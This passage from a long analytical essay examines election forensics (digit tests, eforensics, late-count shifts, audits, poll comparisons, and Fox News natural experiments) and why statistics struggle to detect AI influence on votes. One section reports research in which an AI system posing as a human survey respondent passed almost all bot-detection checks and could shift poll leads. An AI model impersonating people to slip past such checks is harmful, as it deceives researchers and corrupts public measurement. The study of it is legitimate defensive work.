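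Osmanov, Ghaghanidze and colleagues (2024) made a bolder claim on weaker evidence about Georgia's parliamentary election of October 2024. In *Statistical and Mathematical Evidence of Rigged Parliamentary Elections in Georgia*, they simulated 2,500 elections and kept the 803 in which the ruling party, Georgian Dream, won close to its official 54 per cent. Compared with these simulations, the real returns had fewer precincts where the party won about 60 per cent and more where it won a larger share. From the size of the mismatch, they estimated that the most probable number of manipulated votes was 175,000.

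Officials assign voters to precincts by home address, and people who live near each other often share politics, religion or income, so precincts within one electoral district can differ. The calculation assumes instead that voters are assigned more or less at random and that these precincts should therefore have similar results. A second version of the simulation used Georgian Dream's official percentage in every district but gave the party only 51 to 52 per cent overall, less than its official total. Osmanov and colleagues take this as a strong sign of manipulation. Because the inputs were official figures, the shortfall more likely reflects a fault in the simulation.

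Some outside evidence comes from Edison Research's exit poll, which gave Georgian Dream 41 per cent, 13 points below the official result. Edison's polls at three earlier elections had come within about 3 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but reluctance to answer pollsters could account for part of it, and other firms' exit polls that day gave quite different figures. In four precincts, official turnout also exceeded the number of registered voters. These facts justify an investigation, but they do not support the figure of 175,000, which includes votes that Osmanov and colleagues attribute to bribery and coercion.

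In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results by polling station, so there were no detailed official returns to test. The opposition collected and published copies of the tally sheets from most stations, which gave its candidate, Edmundo González, a large majority. Anyone could add up the sheets and compare the total with the announced one, without relying on assumptions about how digits or turnout should be distributed.

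### Clean elections that fail the tests

Germany's federal elections of 1990 and 2005 both failed the second-digit Benford test. *Baseline comparative analysis and review of election forensics* gives chi-square values of 37.87 and 42.60 for district results. Values above about 17 would be rare if the counts followed Benford's law. The review treats the results as possible anomalies, but it is more likely that German district counts don't follow the law. *Introduction to the virtual issue election fraud and electoral integrity* summarises work by Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, who found that counts from fair elections can depart from Benford's law and that counts from manipulated ones can follow it.

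Machine learning has not eliminated false positives. *Novelty Detection for Election Fraud* (2022) reports that a detector tested on simulated elections still produced a significant number, even when the simulated fraud was heavy. The paper recommends using the detector only to decide where to look.

### Pennsylvania 2024

Donald Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by 120,266 votes. In April 2025 the Election Truth Alliance (ETA), a nonprofit run by three people who had met on Reddit, called for a hand audit of the state's paper records. In *Data Analysts Urge for Audit and Investigation of 2024 Pennsylvania Election Results* (2025), it said that returns from three counties had patterns consistent with vote manipulation. It also approached Walter Mebane, whose eforensics model sorts precincts into clean and fraudulent groups. According to Walker and Huseman, the group's name put Mebane off, but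 he wanted the data, and by early May he had written a working paper.

The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Expert on voter fraud finds evidence of serious fraud in Pennsylvania* (2025) reproduces the ETA's summary of Mebane's estimates. Across 9,157 precincts, his model classed 225,440 votes as possibly fraudulent, or 210,392 with further adjustments for differences between counties. Mebane then tried to separate "malevolent" manipulation from ordinary strategic voting, and attributed 111,088 votes to manipulation without the further adjustments and 88,600 with them. His most conservative analysis gave 25,374.

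Whether such numbers exceed the margin depends on the kind of fraud, since a vote stolen from one candidate and given to the other changes the margin by two, while a stuffed ballot changes it by one. Even if all 25,374 votes had been stolen from Kamala Harris, the margin would have moved by about 50,700, less than half of Trump's lead. *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania*, from Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes an interval of 207,757 to 252,978 for the largest estimate. That narrow range covers uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model misclassifies normal politics as fraud.

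The ETA presented the paper as confirmation of its findings, and its supporters cited Mebane in emails to officials. In November 2025 the group sued the state and three counties for a hand count. A judge dismissed the case but allowed the group to refile. The new complaint, filed in August 2026, did not mention Mebane. The ETA's leaders accept that statistics alone can't prove fraud. Mebane told Walker and Huseman that many of the group's interpretations of his work were unsound, but he declined to list them or to argue in public.

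Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith, three political scientists, then ran eforensics on simulated returns that contained no fraud. The model's fraud estimates were similar to those in the Pennsylvania paper. According to Meredith, the model labels a precinct fraudulent when turnout and support for the winner are both unusually high. In Pennsylvania, registered Republicans had turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every county, so enthusiasm for Trump could have produced the pattern by itself.

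Mebane replied that the result was "no surprise", because a simulated election without intentional fraud may still contain strong mobilisation or strategic voting, and his model can flag both. He had acknowledged in his paper that most of the votes classed as manufactured might be false positives. He prefers to check the model against real elections, and points to cases in France and Mexico where it found anomalies and courts or election authorities had annulled results or identified serious problems.

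This reply concedes the main point. Elections with proven problems can show that a test detects fraud, but clean elections are needed to show that it doesn't also flag legitimate votes. Mebane also defines fraud as "malevolent distortions of electors' intentions", and includes distortions that nobody intended. The label might be defensible under that definition, but readers who see "fraudulent votes" next to a margin of victory will think of forged ballots. The ambiguity makes eforensics unusable for detecting AI influence, because it could classify the votes of extra Trump supporters as fraudulent whether a chatbot or ordinary canvassers had brought them to the polls.

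Mebane also took the paper's data from the ETA, although the state offered the same data publicly, and did not check it with election officials. After Walker and Huseman pointed out errors in how he had read the data, he revised which precincts he classed as extreme frauds. His list of counties with notable "malevolent distortions" changed from Philadelphia and Huntingdon to Philadelphia and Bradford.

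Kim's *Fraud Detection Without Specificity* (2026) reports a larger test of eforensics, using 20 years of South Korean elections. For each election, Kim built artificial returns that matched the real turnout and vote shares but contained no fraud. Eforensics classed between 5 and 31 per cent of the units in these artificial returns as fraudulent. Across 58 comparisons, its estimates for the real and artificial returns had a correlation of 0.98.

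The correlation alone does not prove that the real elections were clean, because the artificial returns copied the shape of the real ones, and fraud could have helped create that shape. Kim's other findings are harder to attribute to fraud. The model's largest estimates were for presidential elections from 2002 to 2012, which had drawn no fraud allegations, and they exceeded its estimate for the disputed election of 2020.

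Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's who studies elections in authoritarian countries, told Walker and Huseman that such methods work "well on autocracies" but that he was less sure about democracies. His view fits the evidence. In a competitive democracy, any fraud would probably be small, and local differences in voter enthusiasm would easily hide it.

### Late-counted votes in Bolivia and the United States

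In Bolivia's presidential election of October 2019, the incumbent, Evo Morales, needed a ten-point lead to avoid a run-off. On election night, with about 83 per cent of voting booths counted, he led by 7.87 points. The authorities then published no updates for almost a day. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points. The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, reported a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5 per cent of the count. Protests spread, the military asked Morales to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

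Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, attribute the shift towards Morales in Bolivia's late-counted votes to how the country chooses its vote counters. Officials randomly select each booth's counters from the voters registered there. Where voters have less schooling, so do the counters, who tend to take slightly longer over the paperwork. Those booths also lean towards Morales. Because most results arrived within a few hours, a small delay could move a booth well down the reporting order. The same researchers note in a later paper that ten minutes at the busiest time moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile.

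A gradual drift towards Morales was therefore expected, but a sudden jump at 95 per cent would have been harder to explain. Idrobo and colleagues found that the jump came from errors in the OAS's method and code. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* argues the opposite, with charts in which support for Morales changes sharply at that threshold. Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the patterns in the count can be explained without fraud, not that the election was clean.

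Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared the order in which booths reported results in Bolivia's 2019 election with the order in a 2016 referendum, and attributed 2.88 percentage points of Morales's margin to fraud. In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), Idrobo and colleagues object that the two trends were already converging before the interruption. They also see no reason to expect the trends to match, since any widening of the urban-rural gap would change them.

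Tests of this type can also miss fraud. CEPR, a Washington think tank, published an exercise in which the analyst added false votes to the Bolivian data. Comparing booths within the same precinct exposed the false votes when he added them only to late-reporting booths, but not when he spread them evenly over whole precincts. Persuasion that affected all of a precinct's booths equally would be just as hard to find, because the comparison detects differences between those booths.

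Trump's claims about the 2020 election relied on the same misunderstanding of late-counted votes. His early leads disappeared in several states because postal ballots leaned heavily Democratic and many officials counted them last. Andrew Eggers, Haritz Garro and Justin Grimmer examined statistical claims about that election and found either that the supposed anomaly was normal or that the analysis contained mistakes. Grimmer also reported that a paper by the economist John Lott, which claimed to find anti-Trump fraud, used different variables from those it described. Idrobo and colleagues conclude from such cases that before treating a pattern as evidence of fraud, an analyst must establish that a clean election would seldom produce it, and then check the calculations.

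### Starting from a known cause

The butterfly ballot of 2000 is a rare case in which analysts convincingly measured a small distortion in a US election. Palm Beach County, Florida, listed the presidential candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Some voters who wanted Al Gore punched the hole for Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate. An academic team that included Mebane knew what had gone wrong and where, and could compare the county's election-day votes with its absentee votes, which used a different ballot format. The team estimated that more than 2,000 Gore supporters had voted for Buchanan by mistake, in a state that George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

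The ballots were genuine and the machines read the holes correctly, so a recount could not have restored the lost votes. In that respect, the butterfly ballot is more like AI influence than ballot stuffing is. The team could estimate the ballot's effect because they had identified it as the cause and could compare the affected voters with similar voters who hadn't used it. An analyst who starts from Pennsylvania's returns and searches for odd precincts has no identified cause and no such comparison group.

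Statistics also helped investigators assess specific allegations in a proven fraud case in North Carolina. After the 2018 election in the state's ninth congressional district, officials heard allegations that Republican operatives had tampered with postal ballots. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), a political scientist named Herron compared the Republican candidate's share of postal votes with his share on election day, and made the same comparison for other races. The state board used this analysis as evidence at its hearing and ordered a new election.

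### What recounts and audits settle

A recount or an audit compares the reported result with the ballots themselves. *Don't just trust, always verify* (Greenhalgh and Jefferson, 2025) argues that elections need both hand-marked paper ballots and a check of the computed outcome against them, because voting machines can be misprogrammed as well as hacked. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep sampling ballots until the chance of confirming a wrong winner falls below a fixed limit, such as 5 per cent. If the sample never supports the reported result strongly enough, they count every ballot by hand.

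The sample can be small even when the margin is narrow. Suppose machines report that A beat B by 40,000 votes in a contest with 10 million voters. Each ballot for B that a machine records as a vote for A changes the margin by two, so if A did not really win, the machines must have misread at least 20,000 ballots, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots include none of these is about 0.998^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at roughly 1,500 ballots. If officials compare 1,500 paper ballots with the machine's record of each and find no errors, they have good evidence that A won. The calculation makes no assumptions about turnout, the digits in vote counts or how precincts tend to vote.

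Pennsylvania ran risk-limiting audits and smaller spot checks in 2024, under a chief election official whom the losing party had appointed. Meredith doubts that thousands of false votes could have passed these checks. The ETA says in its own summary that only comparing paper ballots with electronic records can prove manipulation, so both sides agree on what evidence would settle a claim that machines altered the count.

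An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it checks. In Vlasikha, a perfect recount would have confirmed the false result because the false ballots were already in the bags. Auditors therefore also need secure storage and a check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who signed in to vote. Even with reliable ballots, auditors can establish only whether the count was right, not whether a chatbot persuaded any voters.

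## How small a shift returns and polls can reveal

Suppose the earlier hypothetical contest, which A won by 0.4 points, had 10 million voters spread over 5,000 precincts of 2,000 voters each. AI influence that moved 0.3 per cent of voters from B to A would have decided the election while moving an average of six votes per precinct.

### Even shifts leave no pattern

Adding six votes to each of A's totals changes every last digit but not the result of the last-digit test. If 500 totals ended in each digit before, the 500 that ended in 7 now end in 3, the 500 that ended in 8 now end in 4, and so on, so each digit still has 500. Real influence would be less regular, perhaps four votes in one precinct and nine in another, but the distribution stays flat as long as the number of added votes is unrelated to the original last digits. Six votes are also too few to change the distribution of second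 digits noticeably, and persuading voters doesn't make percentages cluster at round numbers.

In an election fingerprint, which plots turnout against the winner's share, a uniform 0.3-point shift toward the winner raises the whole cloud of points without changing its shape. Klimek and colleagues fit their model to the returns themselves, so the raised cloud would become the model's baseline for the country and the fraud estimates would stay the same. Eforensics has the same limitation.

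Differences between precincts would help reveal the influence only if they were large. Suppose the share of voters who saw the content has a standard deviation of 5 points across precincts, and the content wins candidate A one extra vote for every 100 people who saw it. A's gain then has a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. If A's vote share already has a standard deviation of 10 points across precincts, the influence could raise it to 10.05 points at most.

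More detailed returns would not solve the problem, because an election in which AI moved 0.3 per cent of voters to A looks the same as one in which A was that much more popular to begin with.

### Mobilisation as a false signal of fraud

Influence on turnout can leave a visible pattern that can be mistaken for ballot stuffing. If a chatbot brings more of candidate A's supporters to the polls in some precincts than in others, the cloud of precincts on a plot of turnout against A's vote share stretches towards the upper right, as it does when ballots are stuffed for A.

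*Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* found a stretch of this kind, weaker than Russia's but statistically significant, and called it compatible with ballot stuffing. The paper argues that some types of fraud produce links between turnout and vote share that demography and geography cannot explain. That claim is too strong for a mild stretch, which ordinary mobilisation could also explain, as it could in Finland and Pennsylvania.

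Voter lists can help distinguish ballot stuffing from mobilisation. A mobilised supporter signs the list and can confirm that she voted, while a stuffed ballot has either no matching signature or a forged one. Officials could rule out stuffing by checking the lists, but they still wouldn't know why turnout rose, because voters sign the same list whether a chatbot prompted them to vote or a canvasser drove them to the polls.

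Keeping a candidate's opponents from voting moves a precinct in a different direction. Suppose 600 of a precinct's 1,000 eligible people would have voted and split evenly between A and B, but 40 of B's supporters abstain. Turnout falls from 60 to 56 per cent and A's share rises from 50 to 53.6 per cent, so the precinct moves up and to the left on a plot of A's share against turnout. A test for ballot stuffing would probably miss this because it checks for higher turnout. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses of AI it found in 2025 elections.

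### The minimum detectable effect

Returns become more useful when a researcher also knows what share of voters in each precinct saw the content. She can calculate each precinct's swing, the change in A's vote share since the last election, and check whether A gained more where exposure was higher. If she plots swing against exposure and fits a line, its slope estimates the effect on the people exposed. If the content won A one extra vote for every 100 people who saw it, the slope should be 1 point, meaning that the predicted swing to A is 1 percentage point larger in a precinct where everybody saw the content than in one where nobody did.

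Whether she could detect a slope this small depends on the study's minimum detectable effect. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) defines this as the smallest true effect that has a stated chance of producing a statistically significant estimate. Researchers usually set this chance, called the study's power, at 80 per cent and the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent.

These two choices fix the minimum detectable effect as a multiple of the standard error. In a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, an estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Repeated estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect, with 80 per cent of them above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80 per cent of estimates to pass the 1.96 mark, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors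 from zero. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* gives 2.83, a difference too small to matter in practice.

Bloom prefers one-sided tests for social programmes because the people who run a programme want to know only whether it had the intended benefit. A one-sided test lowers the multiple to 2.49. But an AI system could help either candidate, sometimes against its maker's intentions, so a two-sided test is the better choice here.

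For a comparison of precincts, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = residual spread / (spread of exposure × √number of precincts).

The residual spread is the standard deviation of the swing that remains after the researcher has allowed for exposure and everything else she can measure. The spread of exposure is the standard deviation of exposure across precincts. If every precinct had the same exposure, this spread would be zero and she could not estimate the slope. A chatbot that people use about equally everywhere is therefore harder to study than one that is popular in some towns and unknown in others.

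### An example with 5,000 precincts

Suppose an average of 30 per cent of voters saw the content, with a spread of 5 points across the 5,000 precincts. The unexplained swing has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the true effect of the content is to raise A's vote share by 1 point among voters who saw it. A's overall share then rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points. B loses as much, so the margin moves by 0.6 points. Since A won by only 0.4 points, A would have lost without the content.

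A precinct with 35 per cent exposure should swing 0.05 points further to A than one with 30 per cent. The unexplained swing is 3 points, 60 times as large, so the researcher can hope to detect the difference only by using many precincts. With 5,000 precincts, the standard error is 3 / (0.05 × √5,000) = 0.85 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.4 points, more than twice the true effect.

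This calculation treats the precincts as independent, but neighbouring precincts share local news, employers and candidates, so their unexplained swings tend to be correlated. If the 5,000 precincts therefore provide only as much information as 500 independent ones, the standard error rises to 2.7 points and the minimum detectable effect to 7.5.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions, with average exposure fixed at 30 per cent. The last column gives the change in A's margin that the smallest detectable effect would cause.

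| Independent precincts | Spread of exposure | Unexplained swing | Minimum detectable effect on the exposed | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 points | 3 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 3 points | 7.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 5,000 | 5 points | 1 point | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 | 20 points | 3 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 28,000 | 5 points | 3 points | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

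To detect the 1-point effect just by adding precincts, the researcher would need about 28,000 independent ones. Pennsylvania has 9,157, and they are not independent. Larger differences in exposure help much more. If exposure had a spread of 20 points instead of 5, she could detect an effect of 0.6 points in the original 5,000 precincts.

A study can still find an effect below the minimum. MDRC, a US research organisation, points out that an estimate smaller than the minimum detectable effect is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 1 point, a study of 5,000 independent precincts has about a 22 per cent chance of a significant result. But only estimates of roughly 1.7 points or more would count as significant, so a study that found the influence would exaggerate it by at least two thirds. With 500 precincts, the chance falls to about 7 per cent,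 barely above the 5 per cent risk of a false positive when there is no influence.

The example also assumes that the researcher knows the exact exposure in every precinct, which surveys cannot supply. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults that found increasing use of AI for political information. That sample averages about three people in each of the country's 650 constituencies. If random errors in measured exposure were as large as the real differences between precincts, the estimated slope would on average be half its true size. The minimum detectable effect would rise from 2.4 to about 3.4 points.

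### Confounding

Even a precise slope may measure something other than AI influence. Places where people use AI more are likely to differ from other places in age and education, and their politics may have been changing for years before chatbots arrived. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor affects both exposure and the vote, and the researcher mistakes its effect for the effect of exposure.

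A small amount of confounding can outweigh a small effect. Suppose precincts with 5 points more exposure also have more young graduates, and for that reason alone swing to A by an extra 0.2 points. This adds 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 points to the slope, four times the true effect of the content. Adding precincts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

The usual remedy is to compare precincts that are alike in age, education and past swings, but this makes the estimate less precise. Bloom notes that when a comparison isn't random, the standard error grows with the overlap between exposure and the characteristics the researcher adjusts for. If those characteristics account for three quarters of the variation in exposure, the standard error doubles and the minimum detectable effect in the example rises from 2.4 to about 4.8 points. Researchers also can't adjust for characteristics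 they haven't measured. Voters who are already moving towards A may be more likely to ask a chatbot about A, in which case the change of mind caused the exposure.

A useful check is to repeat the calculation with the swing at an election held before chatbots existed. If the precincts where AI use is now heavy were already swinging to A then, the slope reflects an older trend. The check is about as imprecise as the main study. Its minimum detectable effect is 2.4 points, so it could easily miss a bias of 2 points, twice the effect the researcher wants to measure.

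### Comparing results with polls

Polls seem to offer a baseline that requires no data on exposure. If candidate A has 50 per cent in the final polls and wins 53 per cent of the vote, something may have moved voters at the last moment.

The Alan Turing Institute compared election results with polling data in a May 2024 report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*. According to TechInformed, it found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, and no clear evidence that results differed significantly from polling data. Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election research* (2024) shows that the 112 included elections still to come in 2024, so some had no results to compare.

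In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the Institute's research had similarly found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected the 2024 election results. He gave two main reasons: AI accounted for little of the misleading content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the Institute had confirmed 16 viral cases of such content during the UK campaign and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections.

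These are good reasons to doubt that deepfakes swung those elections, but much weaker evidence that chatbots and feeds didn't, because a slanted answer in a private conversation never goes viral and nobody counts it.

Comparing returns with polls adds little, because polls are often wrong by more than any plausible influence would shift the vote. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 points of the two-party vote share, about twice what their published margins of error implied. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the result for only 73 per cent of Senate polls and 88 per cent of presidential polls.

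Averaging many polls removes only part of the error. Polls of the same race tend to miss in the same direction because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and make similar guesses about who will vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated the average size of this shared error at 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races.

If shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5. The minimum detectable effect for a single election is then 2.8 × 2.5 = 7 points of vote share, more than 20 times the 0.3 points in the example. If polls elsewhere are about as accurate as those in US states, even pooling all 19 elections in which the Institute found AI interference would make it possible to detect a shift no smaller than 1.6 points, and only if AI had helped the same kind of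 candidate by the same amount in every one. AI influence could therefore decide a close election without producing a visible gap between polls and results.

Comparing returns with polls can also miss influence that occurred before the polls were taken. If a chatbot wins voters for A in the summer, those voters tell pollsters in October that they support A. The baseline polls then already include the chatbot's effect, so they match the result.

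A gap between polls and results can also have causes other than influence. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fake audio clip circulated in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to Robert Fico despite an apparent lead in the exit polls, and some commentators called it the first election that deepfakes had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that distrustful Fico supporters were often unwilling to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are also weak evidence for the deepfake theory because exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so anyone the clip had won over could have reported a vote for Fico. A large miss in an exit poll suggests that the pollsters reached the wrong mix of voters or that some voters misreported their choice. A polling miss also added to suspicions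 of manipulation in Romania a year later.

Polls are better at measuring change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that if a shared error stays constant, it cancels out when one poll is compared with the next. A researcher could therefore poll before and after a known event, such as an update to a chatbot. Because of chance, the smallest change she could detect with two separate samples of 1,000 people is about 6.3 points. The error may also change between polls, because supporters of a candidate who is behind are less likely to answer. A bad week for B could make B's supporters stop responding without changing anyone's mind.

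Larger online samples do not easily solve the problem. *Survey Statistics* (2026), from a statistics blog, reports Raphael Nishimura's warning that a small, carefully designed random sample tends to have less total error than a very large nonrandom one.

### AI-generated survey responses

AI can also corrupt polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI system that fills in online questionnaires while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of the standard questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led.

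False responses can make polls an unreliable baseline. Ten false responses for A in an evenly split poll of 1,600 people raise A's share by about 0.3 points, as much as the influence in the 5,000-precinct example. False support for A could hide real influence in A's favour, since the result would match the forecast, while false support for B could make an honest win for A look suspicious.

AI respondents can bias a poll even if the people running them only want the fee for completing the survey. Without any partisan instruction, 56.3 per cent of Westwood's artificial respondents preferred the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 and 38.3 per cent the Republican. If such respondents made up 5 per cent of a poll in an evenly divided country, they would add about half a point to the Democrats' two-party share.

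Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from seven online platforms. The proportion that failed at least one test for AI ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with lower figures, under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 per cent from MTurk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check the tool.

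Some of the difference may arise because the tests count different things. The failures that Zhang and colleagues recorded could include people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so 41 per cent is not a direct count of AI systems. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and mix up distinct risks. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Rothschild also worked on the study of polling errors.

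Even the low estimates of false respondents are a problem for an election baseline. If 1 per cent of respondents were false and all backed the same candidate, they would raise that candidate's share in an evenly split poll by half a point. Zhang and colleagues doubt that sophisticated AI respondents are common, partly because the one that escaped all their checks cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not a campaign or foreign government willing to lose money to change a poll.

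Westwood expects polls that recruit people by random address or telephone number to be largely immune to AI respondents, and those that let anyone sign up online to be the most vulnerable. In an open online panel, a growing number of AI respondents during a campaign could look exactly like a swing among voters. Random recruitment would protect comparisons over time from this problem, but it would not remove the shared errors that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured, which all date from before AI could answer a questionnaire convincingly.

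## Natural experiments with television, radio and social media

In a natural experiment, a circumstance such as a cable company's contract or a hill that blocks a television signal exposes some places to a media source but not other, comparable places. Comparing the two groups can remove much of the confounding. Researchers have used natural experiments to measure how media changed real election results. In the best-known case, the estimated shift was less than one percentage point.

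### Fox News reaches some towns before others

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, a month before a US presidential election. It spread unevenly because cable systems had limited channel space and Fox had to negotiate with each cable company. By November 2000 about a fifth of towns with cable carried it, and neighbouring towns often differed because they had different cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used this staggered roll-out to study 9,256 towns in 28 states. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed from 1996 to 2000 in towns with and without Fox, which cancels out any permanent difference between the two groups.

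The design assumes that without Fox, the Republican share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns. In the raw figures, it rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox, from 47.9 to 53.8 per cent, and by 7.1 points in towns without it, from 46.7 to 53.8 per cent. Under that assumption, Fox lowered the Republican share by 1.2 points. The assumption may not hold, because the towns with Fox were larger and more urban and had many more channels, and such places may have been changing politically for other reasons.

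The table shows how the estimate changed as DellaVigna and Kaplan adjusted for these differences. In every row, they weighted towns by the number of votes cast.

| Comparison | Effect on Republican share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | −0.25 points | 0.37 |
| Adjusted for population characteristics | 0.27 points | 0.24 |
| Also adjusted for size of cable system | 0.80 points | 0.26 |
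| Also only within the same congressional district | 0.42 points | 0.15 |
| Within the same county instead of district | 0.69 points | 0.14 |

The estimate changes enough from one adjustment to the next to deserve some suspicion. DellaVigna and Kaplan defend the last two rows by showing that, after these adjustments, a town's vote in 1996 no longer predicted whether it had Fox. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where the true effect must be zero. Towns that got Fox only after 2000 had no extra Republican gain by 2000, and towns that had Fox in 2000 had no significant extra gain between 1992 and 1996, before the channel could have mattered. The second test had a standard error of 0.31 points, twice that of the main estimate, so it could easily have missed a bias as large as the effect.

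Even this large study was only just big enough to detect an effect the size of the within-district estimate, about 0.42 points. That was its minimum detectable effect, given a standard error of 0.15 points.

Fox also seems to have raised turnout, mainly in Democratic districts, although the overall increase was statistically significant only in the within-county comparison. If Fox brought extra Republicans to the polls, it raised turnout and Republican support together, and tests for ballot stuffing can wrongly flag that pattern as fraud.

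### From a difference between towns to viewers persuaded

The 0.42-point effect is an average over whole towns, including people who never watched Fox. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan needed to know how much the channel's arrival had increased its audience.

They used a survey in which people kept television diaries. Where cable carried Fox, the share of residents who watched it for at least one full half-hour in a week was 3.71 percentage points higher. Many other people watched for shorter periods. For CNN, the number of people who recalled watching in the past week was 3.43 times the number who recorded a full half-hour in their diaries. Applying that ratio to Fox gives an increase in audience of 3.71 × 3.43 = 12.7 points.

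Dividing 0.42 by 12.7 gives 3.3 per cent. This needs a small correction because persuading a Democrat takes a vote from the other side, while persuading a non-voter only adds one. With 56 per cent of adults voting and 30.6 per cent voting Democratic, the correction factor is 0.56² / 0.306 = 1.02. The persuasion rate is therefore 3.4 per cent, meaning that Fox persuaded three or four of every 100 viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican.

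The within-county estimate gives a persuasion rate of 8.3 per cent instead. If only people who watched for a full half-hour count as viewers, the two rates become 11.6 and 28.3 per cent. This narrower definition more than triples the persuasion rate without changing the estimated number of votes. Anyone who studies chatbots will similarly have to decide whether a single question about a candidate counts as exposure.

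DellaVigna and Kaplan then estimated the effect on the whole election. They multiplied the midpoint of their two main estimates, 0.55 points, by the 34 per cent of people who could get Fox on cable. This gave 0.19 points, or about 200,000 votes nationwide. The same calculation for Florida gave 10,757 votes, in a state that George W. Bush won by 537. But Florida was not one of the 28 states in the study, so this figure assumes that Fox had the same effect there as elsewhere. Estimates of the counterfactual result often need such an assumption, because the places where exposure happened to vary may not be the places that decided the election.

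### Better records and a smaller estimate

A decade later, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked which towns had actually received Fox. The original study had relied on a printed industry directory that updated only 22 per cent of its entries between 1999 and 2000, while Fox was spreading quickly. According to records from the ratings company Nielsen, about 40 per cent of the towns in the comparison group already had the channel. Martin and Yurukoglu looked up channel listings in old newspapers for 45 communities where the two sources disagreed, and found that Nielsen was right about 42 of them.

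With better records, the estimate fell to 0.36 points within districts and 0.26 within counties, even though correcting exposed towns mislabelled as unexposed usually makes an effect look larger. The county estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Martin and Yurukoglu suggest that the towns listed as carrying Fox in the old directory may have carried it for longer, giving its influence more time to build up. They could not test this because their Nielsen records began in 1998.

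They also reran the placebo test for 1992 to 1996. With the corrected records, the within-district result was 0.28 points, nearly as large as the supposed effect of Fox, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With the original records, the within-county result was −0.69 points and statistically significant, so towns that later got Fox had been moving away from the Republicans. Part of their later Republican gain could have been a return to normal. Fox probably did help the Republicans in 2000, but the roll-out alone is weaker evidence for this than the original study suggested.

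### Channel numbers as an instrument

By 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox, so few places were still without it. Martin and Yurukoglu therefore used differences in its channel number. People who finish a programme on a popular low-numbered channel and look for something else are more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65. The number varied from place to place, largely because cable companies had upgraded their equipment and signed their contracts at different times.

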